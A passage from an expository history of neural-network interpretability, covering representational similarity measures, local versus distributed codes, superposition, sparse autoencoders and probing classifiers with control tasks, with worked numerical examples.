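A measure that also ignored the free mixing that a linear network allows would ignore too much, even though mixing need not affect the output. When a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, some invertible matrix can turn almost any set of activation vectors into almost any other, so the measure would count nearly all networks as identical.

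CKA has a weakness of its own in large networks. Suppose the activations in two networks are independent random numbers, so the networks have nothing in common. With $p$ units in each network and $n$ stimuli, the expected score is roughly

$$\frac{p}{p + n}$$

For 1,000 stimuli, this score is about 0.09 with 100 units and 0.80 with 4,000. The high score arises because every stimulus resembles itself in both networks, and with many units these diagonal entries outweigh all the others. Without a correction, scores could rise as researchers compare larger models, even if the models are not becoming more alike. One remedy is to shuffle the stimuli in one network, recalculate the score, and see how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones.

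### Whether large models converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as models grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when one model learns from images and another from text. Agreement between a language model and a vision model would be more surprising than agreement among the colour networks, which were trained on the same labels, because the two models have no such common target.

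Huh and colleagues mainly compared models by presenting pictures to vision models and matching captions to language models, finding each item's nearest neighbours in both, and measuring how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. The highest overlap was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether this meant strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement. It is well above chance, which would give about 0.01 for lists of ten neighbours drawn from 1,000 items.

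Rishi Jha and colleagues reported stronger evidence for text models in 2025. They trained a system to translate one text model's vectors into another's without any examples of the same text encoded by both. Laakso and Cottrell had needed to know which point belonged to which stimulus, but this system found the match from the arrangement of the points alone, which suggests that the two spaces share a good deal of structure. All the models had learned from human text, however, so the result does not show that models with different kinds of experience would converge.

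*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) returned to the comparison of images and text and found that common similarity measures give larger networks higher scores for statistical reasons. After a correction based on shuffling, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. The models still agreed about which items were near neighbours, but not about the distances between them. This is weaker agreement than Laakso and Cottrell found among their colour networks, where the distances themselves were similar.

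## Whether learning produces distributed representations

Laakso and Cottrell's correlations do not change when activation space is rotated, so they could not show whether each hidden unit had its own clear role or all the units shared every role. Many connectionists nevertheless assumed that learned representations were distributed. Shultz and Elman described network representations as highly distributed, and said this was why weight diagrams were complicated and varied between networks trained on the same problem.

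This assumption combines three claims that need different evidence: that training can produce distributed codes, that it usually does, and that distributed codes are the reason networks generalise. One trained network with a distributed code is enough to show the first. The second requires a survey of many networks, and the third requires a comparison of networks with different codes.

The claims also depend on what "distributed" means. *Distributed vs. local representation* points out that in standard feedforward networks, the same weights store many associations. If that is enough to make a network distributed, then almost any trained network is, including Hinton's family-tree network, which held all its facts in one set of weights. The claim that training usually produces distributed codes would then be nearly empty, so it is more informative when "distributed" refers to patterns of activation.

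### Hanson and Burr on learning and representation

Hanson and Burr (1990), in *What connectionist models learn*, argued that connectionism was distinctive because researchers could use its models to study systematically how learning and representation affect each other. They did not think it was set apart by distributed representations, its departure from explicit rules, or its comparison with the brain. They characterised connectionist models by three features: layers of connected units, rules that repeatedly update the connection strengths, and simple units that all work alike.

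Backpropagation is a clear example of this interaction. A hidden unit's error signal depends on its weights to later units, so what it learns to detect depends on how those units already use its output. As the hidden unit changes, the later units receive different activations and adjust their own weights. In many symbolic programs, by contrast, a designer chooses the representation first, and learning then works within it.

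Some of the earlier results fit well with the view that a network's code depends on what it has to learn and need not be distributed. Hinton's family-tree network encoded the features that helped it answer its particular questions. When Rosenberg removed the articulatory features from NETtalk's outputs and made other changes, the finer branches of the cluster tree came out differently.

Hanson and Burr's two extended examples were NETtalk and PARSNIP, a network that Hanson and Judy Kegl had described in 1987. PARSNIP received a sentence as a string of grammatical categories, such as article, noun and verb, and had to reproduce the string at its output. The sentences came from a large corpus of ordinary English. PARSNIP had 270 input and 270 output units but only 45 hidden units, so the hidden layer had to compress each sentence. There were about a thousand training sentences, too many for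 each to have its own hidden unit. NETtalk and PARSNIP both generalised fairly well to new material. Hanson and Kegl reported that PARSNIP could reproduce new sentences with one clause nested inside another, but failed when the nesting went deeper.

### The commentaries

The journal published the article with replies from other researchers. In *Problems of extension, representation, and computational irreducibility*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes was sympathetic but found the article's concept of representation too vague. He wanted it to specify which structure in the network corresponded to which structure in the thing represented. In mathematics, for example, any regular grammar can be represented by a finite automaton, in the exact sense that the automaton generates the same language. He thought much of the debate between connectionists and their critics suffered from the lack of a comparable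 definition, and that a satisfactory one would have to include meaning as well as form.

This objection applies to claims about distributed codes, because researchers must decide what it takes for a unit to represent something before they can count how many units represent an item. The automata that Giles and colleagues later extracted from recurrent networks came closer to Suppes's standard, because a reader could check whether an automaton and its network accepted the same strings.

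Suppes also suspected that many features of a trained network were accidents of its history, and compared studying them to attaching importance to the exact order of heads and tails in flips of a fair coin. He therefore suggested a probabilistic theory of the training procedure instead of a theory of the particular networks it produced. In an earlier comparison of three NETtalk networks, the weights and the roles of single units varied, as Suppes would have expected, but the main branches of the cluster trees did not.

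His most pessimistic suggestion was that large networks might be computationally irreducible, meaning that no description smaller than the network could explain in detail how it works. Researchers could then only run the network to see what it did. If NETtalk or PARSNIP grew by several orders of magnitude, researchers might have to settle for a schematic understanding. This is a conjecture, and a network could be irreducible in its details and still have broad regularities that an analyst can describe.

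Suppes also cared less about whether PARSNIP could generalise to new sentences than about whether it could keep learning after its first round of training, if its thousand sentences became 10,000. He compared this to his own set theory course, which has a sequence of about 650 theorems. A student has no hope of proving Theorem 353 from the axioms alone, and must pick out the one or two earlier theorems that help. Suppes did not see how a network would do this, though he added that standard theorem-proving programs had not seriously addressed the problem either.

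In *Learning and representation*, his reply to the commentators, Hanson (1990) cited mathematical work including Blum and Rivest's proof that training a network of only three nodes is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. The proof has some bearing on whether a network can be extended indefinitely, but it concerns the worst case, so it does not show whether PARSNIP would have managed 10,000 ordinary sentences.

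In *Relatively local neurons in a distributed representation*, Barash (1990) discussed the article using neurophysiological recordings from the parietal cortex. The middle position in his title fits the neurons in area 7a. Each neuron responds to flashes in only part of the visual field, but locating a flash still requires many neurons, so "local" and "distributed" are better treated here as the ends of a scale.

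### Weighing the early networks

NETtalk falls between those extremes. On average, about a fifth of its hidden units were highly active for a given letter, so the average unit must have been highly active for about a fifth of the letters. If each of the 79 letter-to-sound pairs had had its own unit, the share of units active for a given letter would have been a little over 1%. NETtalk had 80 hidden units, enough for such a code, but the code might have been hard to learn because each unit would have had to recognise all the contexts in which its letter made a particular sound.

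The family-tree network represented people in a distributed way, but it represented their properties partly locally, with one unit for nationality and another for generation. It also had to use shared units for people because the layer was too narrow to give each person a separate one. The sonar network's units are harder to classify as local or distributed because there was no agreed list of features to compare them with.

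These networks show that training can produce distributed codes, but they are much weaker evidence that it usually does, because there were few of them and researchers chose their sizes. Bullinaria, for example, gave his reading network about ten times as many hidden units as it needed to get a highly distributed code that would tolerate damage.

The family-tree network also helps to separate distribution from generalisation. As in the example of the apes and onions, what a network learns about an item with pattern $u$ spreads to an item with pattern $v$ in proportion to their overlap:

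$$u \cdot v = \sum_i u_i v_i$$

Rotating the hidden space doesn't change the overlap between any two people's hidden patterns. We could take a code with one unit for generation and another for nationality and rotate it until no unit had a describable role, and what the network learned about one person would still carry over to others exactly as before. The usual argument for distributed codes is therefore a reason to expect similar people to have overlapping patterns, but not to expect single units to be uninterpretable.

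### Interpretable bands in a logic network

Mozer and Smolensky wrote in 1989 that if you look inside a connectionist network, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". Berkeley quotes this remark in *What the #\$\*%! is a Subsymbol?* and then describes a network that looked much tidier. He and his colleagues had published their analysis of that network two years before he discussed its philosophical implications.

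Berkeley, Dawson, Medler and colleagues (1995), in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, trained the network to identify the type of a simple logical argument and judge whether it was valid. A typical argument was "If A then B; A; therefore B", known as modus ponens. The training set had 576 arguments, and the network had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units. These were value units, which respond most strongly to one particular total input and less to anything above or below it:

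$$y = e^{-\pi (x - \mu)^2}$$

Here $x$ is the total input and $\mu$ the value at which the activation peaks. After training, Berkeley and colleagues fixed the weights, presented every argument again and drew a plot for each hidden unit with one dot per argument. A dot's horizontal position showed the unit's activation, and a random vertical shift kept the dots from overlapping. On many plots, the dots gathered into separate vertical bands.

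They then looked for input properties that every argument in a band shared. They counted a property as a "definite feature" if one input bit had the same value throughout the band, or if two bits were always equal or always opposite. Hidden unit 8 gave the clearest result:

| Band | Arguments | Mean activation | Connective in the first premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | if … then |
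| C | 192 | 0.82 | not both … and |

The unit therefore encoded each connective as a different level of activation. It would have looked like a "not both" detector to anyone who examined only its strongest responses.

Two weights can approximately reproduce this pattern. Two input units coded the connective, as 01 for "or", 11 for "if … then" and 10 for "not both". If their weights to unit 8 are 0.25 and −1.07, all its other weights are zero and its activation peaks at a net input of 0, then its activation is 0.03 for "or", 0.12 for "if … then" and 0.82 for "not both". A logistic unit with the same weights would also have three bands, because the three codes produce only three net inputs. So some of the banding comes from using a few binary inputs.

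The bell-shaped activation function of a value unit makes it easier for one unit to detect that two bits are equal. With weights of +1 and −1 and a peak at 0, a value unit has an activation of 1 when the bits match and about 0.04 when they differ in either direction. A logistic unit would give an intermediate activation when they match and opposite responses to the two kinds of mismatch. This is why the symmetry network built from logistic units needed two hidden units to detect all the asymmetrical patterns. Value units are therefore well suited to a logic task, where the answer depends heavily on whether two letters are the same.

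Most units in the network were harder to label than unit 8. In unit 3, 456 arguments fell into a band near zero with no definite features. Another 86 had activations around 0.99, and in all of them the first letter of the first premise matched the conclusion and the second matched the other premise. A band of only 12, around 0.81, had several more features in common. These are unlikely to be coincidental, because if the 14 input bits were independent coin flips, 12 random arguments would share only about 0.05 definite features on average. Five random arguments would share more than six.

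Berkeley and colleagues also found that every valid modus ponens argument produced the same combination of bands across all ten hidden units. Together, the properties of those bands amounted to a rule that nearly matched the textbook one. The rule required an "if … then" premise, the right letters in the right places, and a first letter that was negated in both places or in neither. The textbook rule also requires this of the second letter, but the training set was so restricted that the network did not need to learn it. Taken literally, the network's rule would accept "If A then B; A; therefore not B".

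Berkeley took the results as preliminary evidence that connectionist networks are symbolic systems. Smolensky had proposed in 1988 that the activities of single units are "subsymbols", finer-grained than the symbols of traditional programs, and Berkeley thought the difference might be smaller than people supposed. Piercey and Dawson, in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, called this kind of conclusion premature. In coarse coding, each unit responds to a broad range of cases, and the units' combined responses narrow down the possibilities. The modus ponens result fits this description because unit 8's "if … then" band contains 192 arguments, and recognising a valid modus ponens takes other units as well. The network's representation of connectives is therefore local, although its representation of argument types is distributed.

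In another paper, *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley points out that the network's sensitivity to the connective was predictable, since the task cannot be done without it. But the task did not require a single unit to carry that information, so the tidy bands of unit 8 are a real finding about how the network encodes the connective. They are weaker evidence about how the network reaches its answers, because the method records activations without altering the network.

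### When networks learn selective units

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that researchers had been too quick to dismiss local codes in the brain. Some neurons respond to very few of the things an experimenter presents, but such recordings are hard to interpret. If a neuron responds to 1% of all familiar objects, there is a 37% chance that it will respond to exactly one of 100 randomly chosen pictures, and so appear to stand for that object alone. In an artificial network, researchers can test a unit on every item the network has learned.

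Bowers and colleagues did this in 2014 with recurrent networks that had to hold several words in memory at once. They started from a problem with adding patterns together, often called the superposition catastrophe. Suppose four words have these codes:

| Word | Pattern |
|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 0 |
| B | 0 0 1 1 |
| C | 1 0 1 0 |
| D | 0 1 0 1 |

Suppose a network represents the words A, B, C and D as patterns of activity over the same four units. Each word is easy to identify by itself, but A and B together activate all four units, and so do C and D, so the activity doesn't show which pair is present. With one unit per word, every combination is distinct. Bowers and colleagues found that networks trained to hold several words over the same units learned local codes for letters and words, and learned more of them when they had to hold more words at once.

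In a 2016 study of similar networks, they found that the ones that succeeded in recalling new words had learned local codes. This challenges the claim that networks generalise because their codes are distributed. But a new word has no unit of its own, so the useful local units presumably stood for parts of words, such as letters. The word would then be represented by a pattern over several units that are also used for other words, so the result fits the rotation argument better than a simple argument for local codes.

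Results for feedforward networks were more mixed. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, used artificial data to vary one condition at a time. The number of local units rose and then fell as the hidden layer grew, and the peak depended on the size of the input, the number of examples and how sparse the input was. The number increased with dropout, which randomly turns off units during training, and fell sharply when each class had its own output unit.

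Gale and colleagues then looked for object detectors in AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and in 2020 reported that no unit was nearly as selective as those in the recurrent networks. They also found that some popular measures made units look far more selective than they were. For example, if a unit's 60 strongest responses are all to butterflies, it looks perfectly selective on a measure that checks only those 60, but it could fail to respond strongly to 95% of the collection's 1,300 butterfly pictures.

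If a network has too few hidden units for each item to have its own, items must share units, as in the family-tree network. Extra units allow local codes but don't require them. The task can favour local codes by requiring the network to keep several items active at once.

The activation function matters because the hidden space of a logistic or Gaussian network, unlike that of a linear one, cannot be rotated freely, so individual units have a special status. A penalty on activity can then favour selective units. Suppose training penalises the sum of the absolute activations. The penalty is 1 for a feature carried by one unit, as (1, 0), but about 1.41 for the same feature rotated halfway between two units, as (0.71, 0.71). A penalty on the sum of squares would be 1 in both cases, so it would not favour either code.

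### Three features in two units

A network might also have interpretable features without interpretable units. Under superposition, features are overlapping directions and can outnumber the units. Suppose there are two hidden units and three features, A, B and C. We can place the features 120 degrees apart:

$$d_A = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_B = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_C = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

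The hidden state is the sum of the directions of the features present (these units can have negative activations). To read out a feature, the next layer multiplies the hidden state by the feature's direction, unit by unit, and adds up the products. A feature contributes 1 to its own readout and −½ to each of the others, because the cosine of the 120-degree angle between their directions is −½. The next layer then sets negative readouts to zero.

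| Features present | Hidden state | Readouts for A, B, C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is present, it can be recovered perfectly from the hidden state. When two are present, each weakens the other by half. All three together cancel out, leaving the hidden state the same as when none is present. Bowers and colleagues studied the same kind of interference.

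Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each is present with probability $p$, independently of the others. The alternative is to give A and B a unit each and drop C, always guessing its average value. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{shared: } \tfrac32 p^2(1-p) + 3p^3, \qquad\qquad \text{dropping C: } p(1-p)$$

If each feature is present 5% of the time, the shared code's error is about 0.004, compared with 0.048 for dropping C. If each is present half the time, dropping C has the lower error, 0.25 compared with 0.56. With this readout, the two errors are equal when $p = 1/3$.

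Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar trade-off in small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). When features occurred often, the networks represented only the most important ones. When features were rare, the networks represented more of them than they had dimensions, which is called superposition, and sometimes arranged them in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. These results show that training can produce superposition under controlled conditions, but not how much of it there is in a large language model, where nobody has a complete list of the features.

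Looking at single units in the worked example would be misleading. The first unit has a positive activation for A and the same negative activation for B and C, while the second does not respond to A. Neither unit stands for one feature, although each feature has a definite direction. Clustering the hidden states might not help either, because the hidden state is the same when all three features are absent as when all three are present.

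### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that rarely occur together, a researcher can try to find them by training a second network on the activations of the first. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $h$, turns it into a longer list of feature strengths $f$, and tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

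In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which favours using only a few at a time. Each column of $W_d$ gives the direction of one feature, and researchers usually fix its length at 1 so that training cannot reduce the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the strengths. For the two-unit network, a good result would be three columns pointing along $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$.

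The penalty also introduces errors. If only A is present, with a strength of 1, the best value is $1 - \lambda/2$, so a $\lambda$ of 0.2 reduces it to 0.9. When A and B are both present, representing them separately at full strength incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. Their combined hidden state has a length of 1, so representing it with a single new direction would incur a penalty of only $\lambda$. If A and B often occur together, the autoencoder can reduce its total penalty by adding a feature for "A and B", even though the original network never stored one.

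The early results were nevertheless encouraging. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a layer of 512 units in a small language model and obtained thousands of features, which people found easier to interpret than the units. In 2024 Anthropic researchers used it to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a readable label because it shows that the feature affects the model's behaviour.

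Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related method to trace how features affect one another. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that features for Texas were active before it answered. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. They estimated that their approach gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

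Other studies from 2025 questioned whether the method finds the features that a network actually uses. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had met the same problem when they compared hidden units across NETtalk networks, but here only the autoencoder differed between runs.

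Leask and colleagues found that features from large autoencoders could often be broken down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". One could call any of these features the natural unit of description, and the size of the autoencoder partly determines which a researcher finds. Heap and colleagues applied autoencoders to transformers with random, untrained weights. The resulting features scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability as those from trained models. Some of the features' apparent meaning must therefore come from the text or the scoring method.

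*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested recovery more directly, using artificial activations built from known features. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features, which is possible because a few common features can account for most of the variation. On activations from real language models, the study compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some normally trained parts were left random. The ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability and 0.72 on a test of changing the model's behaviour, while the partly random ones scored 0.87 and 0.73. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions a network learned.

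## From early analysis to trained probes

A researcher who already knows which property to look for does not have to recover all of a network's features. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that property from the network's activations, and then measure how often it is right. Probes are now among the most widely used tools for studying language models. Like the early analysts, the people who use them want to know what training has put into a network's hidden activity. There is fairly good evidence that the early methods resemble probes, but little evidence that they influenced the development of probing.

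### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know if one layer of a language model carries information about whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. We run 2,000 sentences through the model and record the layer's activation vector just before each verb. We label each vector 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. We then train a probe on 1,500 of the labelled vectors, without changing the model's weights, and test it on the other 500. If half the subjects are plural, guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so a test score of 95% would mean the activations carry information about grammatical number.

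A common choice is a logistic probe:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ holds one weight for each unit, $b$ is a bias, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the subject is plural. With two units, an activation vector of (0.9, 0.2), weights of (4, −2) and a bias of −1, the total is 2.2 and $p$ is 0.90. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy, which for one example with label $z$ is

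$$-z\log p - (1 - z)\log(1 - p)$$

For this vector, the penalty is about 0.1 if the subject is plural and 2.3 if it is singular.

A logistic output unit uses the same formula for $p$. A logistic probe is in effect an extra output unit added to a trained network, except that its errors don't change the network's weights.

In the clustering studies, researchers looked for structure first and named it afterwards, whereas a researcher using a probe chooses a property first and then measures how well a classifier can predict it from the hidden layer. A probe can also ignore most of that layer and put all its weight on one unit, as the output unit for "voiced" did in the invented example with four sounds.

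The disadvantage is that a probe cannot detect a property nobody thought to label. A probe for tongue height might well have succeeded on Rosenberg's version of NETtalk, but researchers could not have learned from its score that English spelling was part of the reason.

### Discriminant analysis in the 1990s

Rosenberg came close to probing in 1987, when he predicted tongue position from the hidden activations, but he used all ten vowels to fit the prediction and had none left to test it on.

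Canonical discriminant analysis, a version of the method Bullinaria tried on his reading network, is a closer match. It can find several directions that separate the analyst's groups, and the first direction $w$ maximises

$$\frac{w^\top B\, w}{w^\top S\, w}$$

where $B$ measures the variation between groups and $S$ the variation within them. PCA, by contrast, uses no labels and would follow the largest variation even if it had nothing to do with the groups.

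Wiles and Bloesch, in *Operators and curried functions*, applied this method to a simple recurrent network with five hidden units. Each sequence began with a code for AND, OR or exclusive-or, followed by a string of 0s and 1s. The network had to retain the chosen function and apply it at every step to the current bit and its own previous output. Wiles and Bloesch labelled the hidden states with six classes, one for each combination of function and output. The first discriminant direction separated the three functions, and the third separated outputs of 0 from outputs of 1.

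Wiles and Bloesch had partly taught the network this arrangement. During training they added five "hint" output units, whose targets specified everything the network needed to remember for later steps. The hidden layer had to carry that information to get the hints right. They got similar results when they clustered the states first and then applied discriminant analysis to the clusters, so the six supplied labels alone do not explain the six regions.

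Wiles and Ollila, in *Intersecting regions*, chose labels that the training task did not supply. Their network had to reproduce descriptions of simple scenes through a layer of 20 hidden units. Each scene had two locations, and each location was either empty or held an object with one of three shapes and one of three colours. This gave ten possibilities per location and 100 scenes in all. When they labelled the hidden states by colour, the states formed overlapping regions, and the state for a scene with a red object and a blue one lay where the "red" and "blue" regions overlapped. Labelling the same states by shape produced a different set of overlapping regions along other directions.

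The states also separated by the number of objects in the scene. This surprised Wiles and Ollila, because the output had to report only individual features. They suggested that 20 hidden units left room for information the task did not require, and found that a network with eight hidden units did not separate the scenes by number of objects.

A linear probe on the raw input, used as a baseline, would have made the result less surprising. The network had 12 input units, exactly enough to code three shapes and three colours at each of two locations. With that coding, each object turns on two inputs, so the number of objects is half the number of active inputs, and a linear probe could count them perfectly. It is therefore more interesting that the smaller network lost this easy separation than that the larger one had it.

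The main difference from a modern probe is that neither study reported a classifier's accuracy on held-out examples. Bullinaria came closer to modern probing by testing his directions on new words and trying the same method on randomly assigned groups.

### A probe at every layer

The word "probe" became common after Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers to many layers of image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers placed at different points to take the temperature. Each probe had to predict the same categories as the network itself:

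$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

Here $h_k$ is the activation vector at layer $k$, and softmax turns one total per category into probabilities that add up to 1. This extends the logistic probe to more than two categories. Training the probe can't get stuck in a false minimum, so a poor score reflects the activations more than bad luck in training.

The probes' error fell at almost every step through ResNet-50, a deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The layers had too many activations for a probe of manageable size, so Alain and Bengio pooled each channel (a map of one feature's strength across the image) into a single number.

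| Channels, and inputs to the probe | Layers probed | Error, first to last of these layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the image itself) | 1 | 99% |
| 256 | 3 | 94% to 88% |
| 512 | 4 | 87% to 76% |
| 1,024 | 6 | 77% to 51% |
| 2,048 | 3 | 41% to 31% |

The later layers cannot contain information about the image that the earlier ones lack, because the network computes them from the earlier ones. For a chain $X \to Y \to Z$, information theory gives this as

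$$I(X; Z) \le I(X; Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. The falling error therefore means that the categories become easier for a linear classifier to separate. Only the last layer has to feed such a classifier, so Alain and Bengio found the steady improvement at earlier layers striking.

Part of the fall in error from layer to layer comes from how it was measured. Probes on later layers received more numbers, while the image itself was reduced to three, which explains why the probe on the image did little better than guessing. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six layers with the same number of channels, so the size of the probe cannot account for the whole trend.

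They also probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. A probe on the image had an error rate of 8%, while a probe on some of the random layers had an error rate of only 2%. Anyone who saw only the 2% figure might have wrongly attributed it to training.

In another experiment, Alain and Bengio used probes to reveal a fault that was not apparent from the network's overall performance. They built a network with 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned the digits, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half.

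### Testing a strategy for arithmetic

Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the network's own answer. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema instead used probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to compare two ideas about how a network reached its answer (*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, 2017).

Their networks read arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time. The expressions contained numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and brackets. They analyzed one of these networks, a gated recurrent network with 15 hidden units. This type of network is a later variation on Elman's design that can control how much of its previous state it keeps. They trained it only to output the value of the whole expression.

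A person could solve such an expression in at least two ways. The recursive strategy is to work out each bracket separately while storing the unfinished results from outside it. The cumulative strategy is to keep a running total and remember whether to add or subtract the next number. In 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), just after the 3, the recursive strategy gives −1, the value inside the current bracket. The cumulative strategy gives 6, which is 5 − 2 + 3, because the two minus signs before the 3 cancel.

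Hupkes and colleagues calculated the value each strategy required after every symbol, then trained linear probes to predict those values from the hidden states. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another probe predicted whether the network should be adding or subtracting with 98 to 100% accuracy on expressions of up to five numbers and 93% on those with nine.

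Comparing the two correlations is more informative than either alone. Both probes used the same hidden states and the same kind of classifier, so a probe's general ability to fit data cannot easily explain why one strategy did so much better.

Hupkes and colleagues concluded, however, that the network followed the cumulative strategy only roughly. The cumulative probes did poorly on expressions whose brackets all close at the end, such as 5 − (2 + (3 − 7)), although the strategy should handle these easily. The probes' predicted totals also changed smoothly with every symbol, while the true running total changes only at a number.

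They had first tried reading single units, much as researchers did in the 1980s. Two units changed sharply whenever the network needed to switch between adding and subtracting, but one of them had almost no direct effect on the output. They could not tell from plots alone whether the network really computed the switch. The probes could combine all 15 units and test thousands of expressions, but did not settle that question.

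### Who cited whom

Wiles and her colleagues knew of similar work by other connectionists. Wiles and Ollila presented their study as an extension of Elman's work on clusters and of Giles and colleagues' work on extracting automata, and Wiles and Bloesch thanked Elman for discussions. No similar citations or acknowledgments connect their work to the probing studies.

Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) starts its history in 2015, when Köhn, as well as Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word embeddings, the vectors that language-processing systems use to represent words. In 2016 Shi and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states of a translation network to see how much syntax it had learned. Belinkov cites none of the connectionist analyses. Alain and Bengio's oldest reference is from 2009, and the closest predecessor they name is from 2011. Hupkes and colleagues do cite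 Elman, but for the design of the simple recurrent network. For methods similar to their own, they cite papers from 2016 and 2017.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the idea to neuroscience instead. From 2003, Cox and Savoy and others trained classifiers on brain scans to predict what people were seeing. Those studies came well before the first probing papers, but neither Alain and Bengio nor Belinkov cites them, so the references do not show influence from neuroscience either.

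Missing citations are weak evidence that there was no influence. Bengio has worked on neural networks since the late 1980s, so he may well have known some of the earlier analyses. But the resemblance can be explained without influence. Wiles and her colleagues took discriminant analysis from general works on statistics, and linear classifiers were just as familiar to the researchers of 2015. Anyone with activation vectors and labels might have thought of combining them.

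Barez and colleagues count Hinton's family-tree network, Elman's trajectories and the extraction of automata among the forerunners of today's research, but this judgement, made "from today's perspective", is about resemblance. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a more recent case in which earlier work was forgotten. Researchers who turned from images to language models around 2021 often reinvented methods that language researchers had used since 2016, and popular guides for newcomers started their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022.

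### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may score well because the probe itself has learned the property. For example, many words nearly always have the same part of speech, and a word's activation vector usually still contains enough information to identify the word. A flexible probe trained to label parts of speech could in effect memorise that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It would then do well on new sentences made from the same words, even if the model had no general code for nouns and verbs.

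In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how easily a probe can do this. They replaced the real labels with random ones, but kept the label the same wherever a word appeared. If "table" is in category 7, it is in category 7 in every sentence. Nothing in the language model can correspond to these categories, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

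$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Here is an invented example with two probes on the same layer:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
| With a hidden layer of its own | 96% | 89% | 7 points |

The second probe is slightly more accurate but much better at memorising arbitrary lists, so its 96% is weaker evidence about the language model. According to Belinkov, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tended to have high selectivity and nonlinear probes low selectivity.

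Low selectivity does not prove that a probe memorised the real task. The second probe could have memorised the parts of speech, or it could have used a simple distinction present in the activations. These control tasks are also hard to apply to properties of whole sentences, because most sentences do not recur.

Bullinaria's random grouping of words in the 1990s served a similar purpose to Hewitt and Liang's random labels. The main difference is that Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on new occurrences of the words, so each word had to keep the same random label every time it appeared.

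Random labels do not test whether the structure a probe finds was already present in the input. To test that, a researcher needs to keep the real labels and either replace the network with an untrained one or train the probe directly on the input. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that without proper experimental design, many probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Tony Plate had raised a similar concern about Elman's word clusters. Baselines have reduced this problem considerably, because researchers can now report how much better a probe does on the trained network than on an untrained one.

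Researchers have disagreed about whether probes should be simple. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that the most powerful probe is the best one for estimating how much information a layer contains. The objection is that such a probe can find almost anything that the input determines. Ivanova and colleagues describe this problem with the neuroscientists' phrase "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough classifier could identify a face from activity in the retina, but that would not show that the retina recognises faces.

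The disagreement comes from two different questions. A powerful probe is suited to finding out whether the information is there, and a simple one to finding out whether it is easy to extract. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed a compromise that measures how short a message could convey all the labels to someone who already has the activations. A short message is enough if the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, but a complicated pattern requires a longer one, even if a large probe would eventually reach the same accuracy.

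### The choice of label

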